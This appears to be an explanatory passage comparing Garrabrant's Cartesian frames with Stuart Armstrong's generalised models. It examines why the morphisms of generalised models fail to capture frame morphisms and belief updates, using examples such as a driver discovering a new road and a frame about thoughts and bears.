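Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, relates frames to his own generalised models. A generalised model has a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a probability distribution over the possible combinations of their values. In *Generalised models*, the total probability need not be 1. A morphism is a relation that pairs compatible combinations from two models, subject to conditions on their probabilities.

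Armstrong represents a frame (A, E, ·) over W with three features: the agent option, the environment option and the world. He takes any Q for which Q(a, e, w) is positive exactly when a · e = w, so the world a · e has probability 1 given a and e. A morphism (g, h) becomes the relation that pairs (a, e, w) with (b, f, w) whenever g(a) = b and h(f) = e. Forgetting Q turns these models back into frames, and Armstrong says this gives a functor whose image includes every frame and every morphism.

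The correspondence covers every frame but misses most morphisms. As *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* explains, a set of possibilities in one model can't be more probable than everything compatible with it in the other. When the driver discovers the countryside road, her new model gives that road positive probability, but no old road maps to it, so nothing in the old model is compatible with it. The obvious morphism between her two frames is therefore not a morphism of generalised models. The same problem arises if h is not surjective on columns. If g and h are both surjective, the frames have the same rows and columns apart from duplicates. So for frames with options on both sides, the correspondence covers only morphisms between biextensionally equivalent frames, and excludes those that show one agent to be stronger than another.

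Giving the new road probability zero would allow the morphism. But calculating the probability of a world given that road would then require dividing by zero, as with the five-dollar bill that Emmy is certain not to take.

Armstrong uses Garrabrant's frame about thoughts and bears as his example, and suggests giving each of its eight cells probability 1/8. He also splits the agent's option into two features, the colour it thinks about and whether it goes for a walk, whereas a frame has only a set of four rows. If the worlds leave out the agent's thoughts, merging the duplicate rows leaves four cells, each with the combined probability of its duplicates, 1/4. Leaving out the thoughts changes the set of worlds, which a morphism of generalised models can do, but frames need the relabelling functor for it.

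Armstrong lists the poor fit between features and the category theory among his model's weaknesses. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* argues that nobody has found the right morphisms, since the existing ones don't capture even a simple update of beliefs on new evidence. It suggests replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. Until someone settles what the morphisms should be, it isn't clear what a full translation of Cartesian frames would have to preserve.
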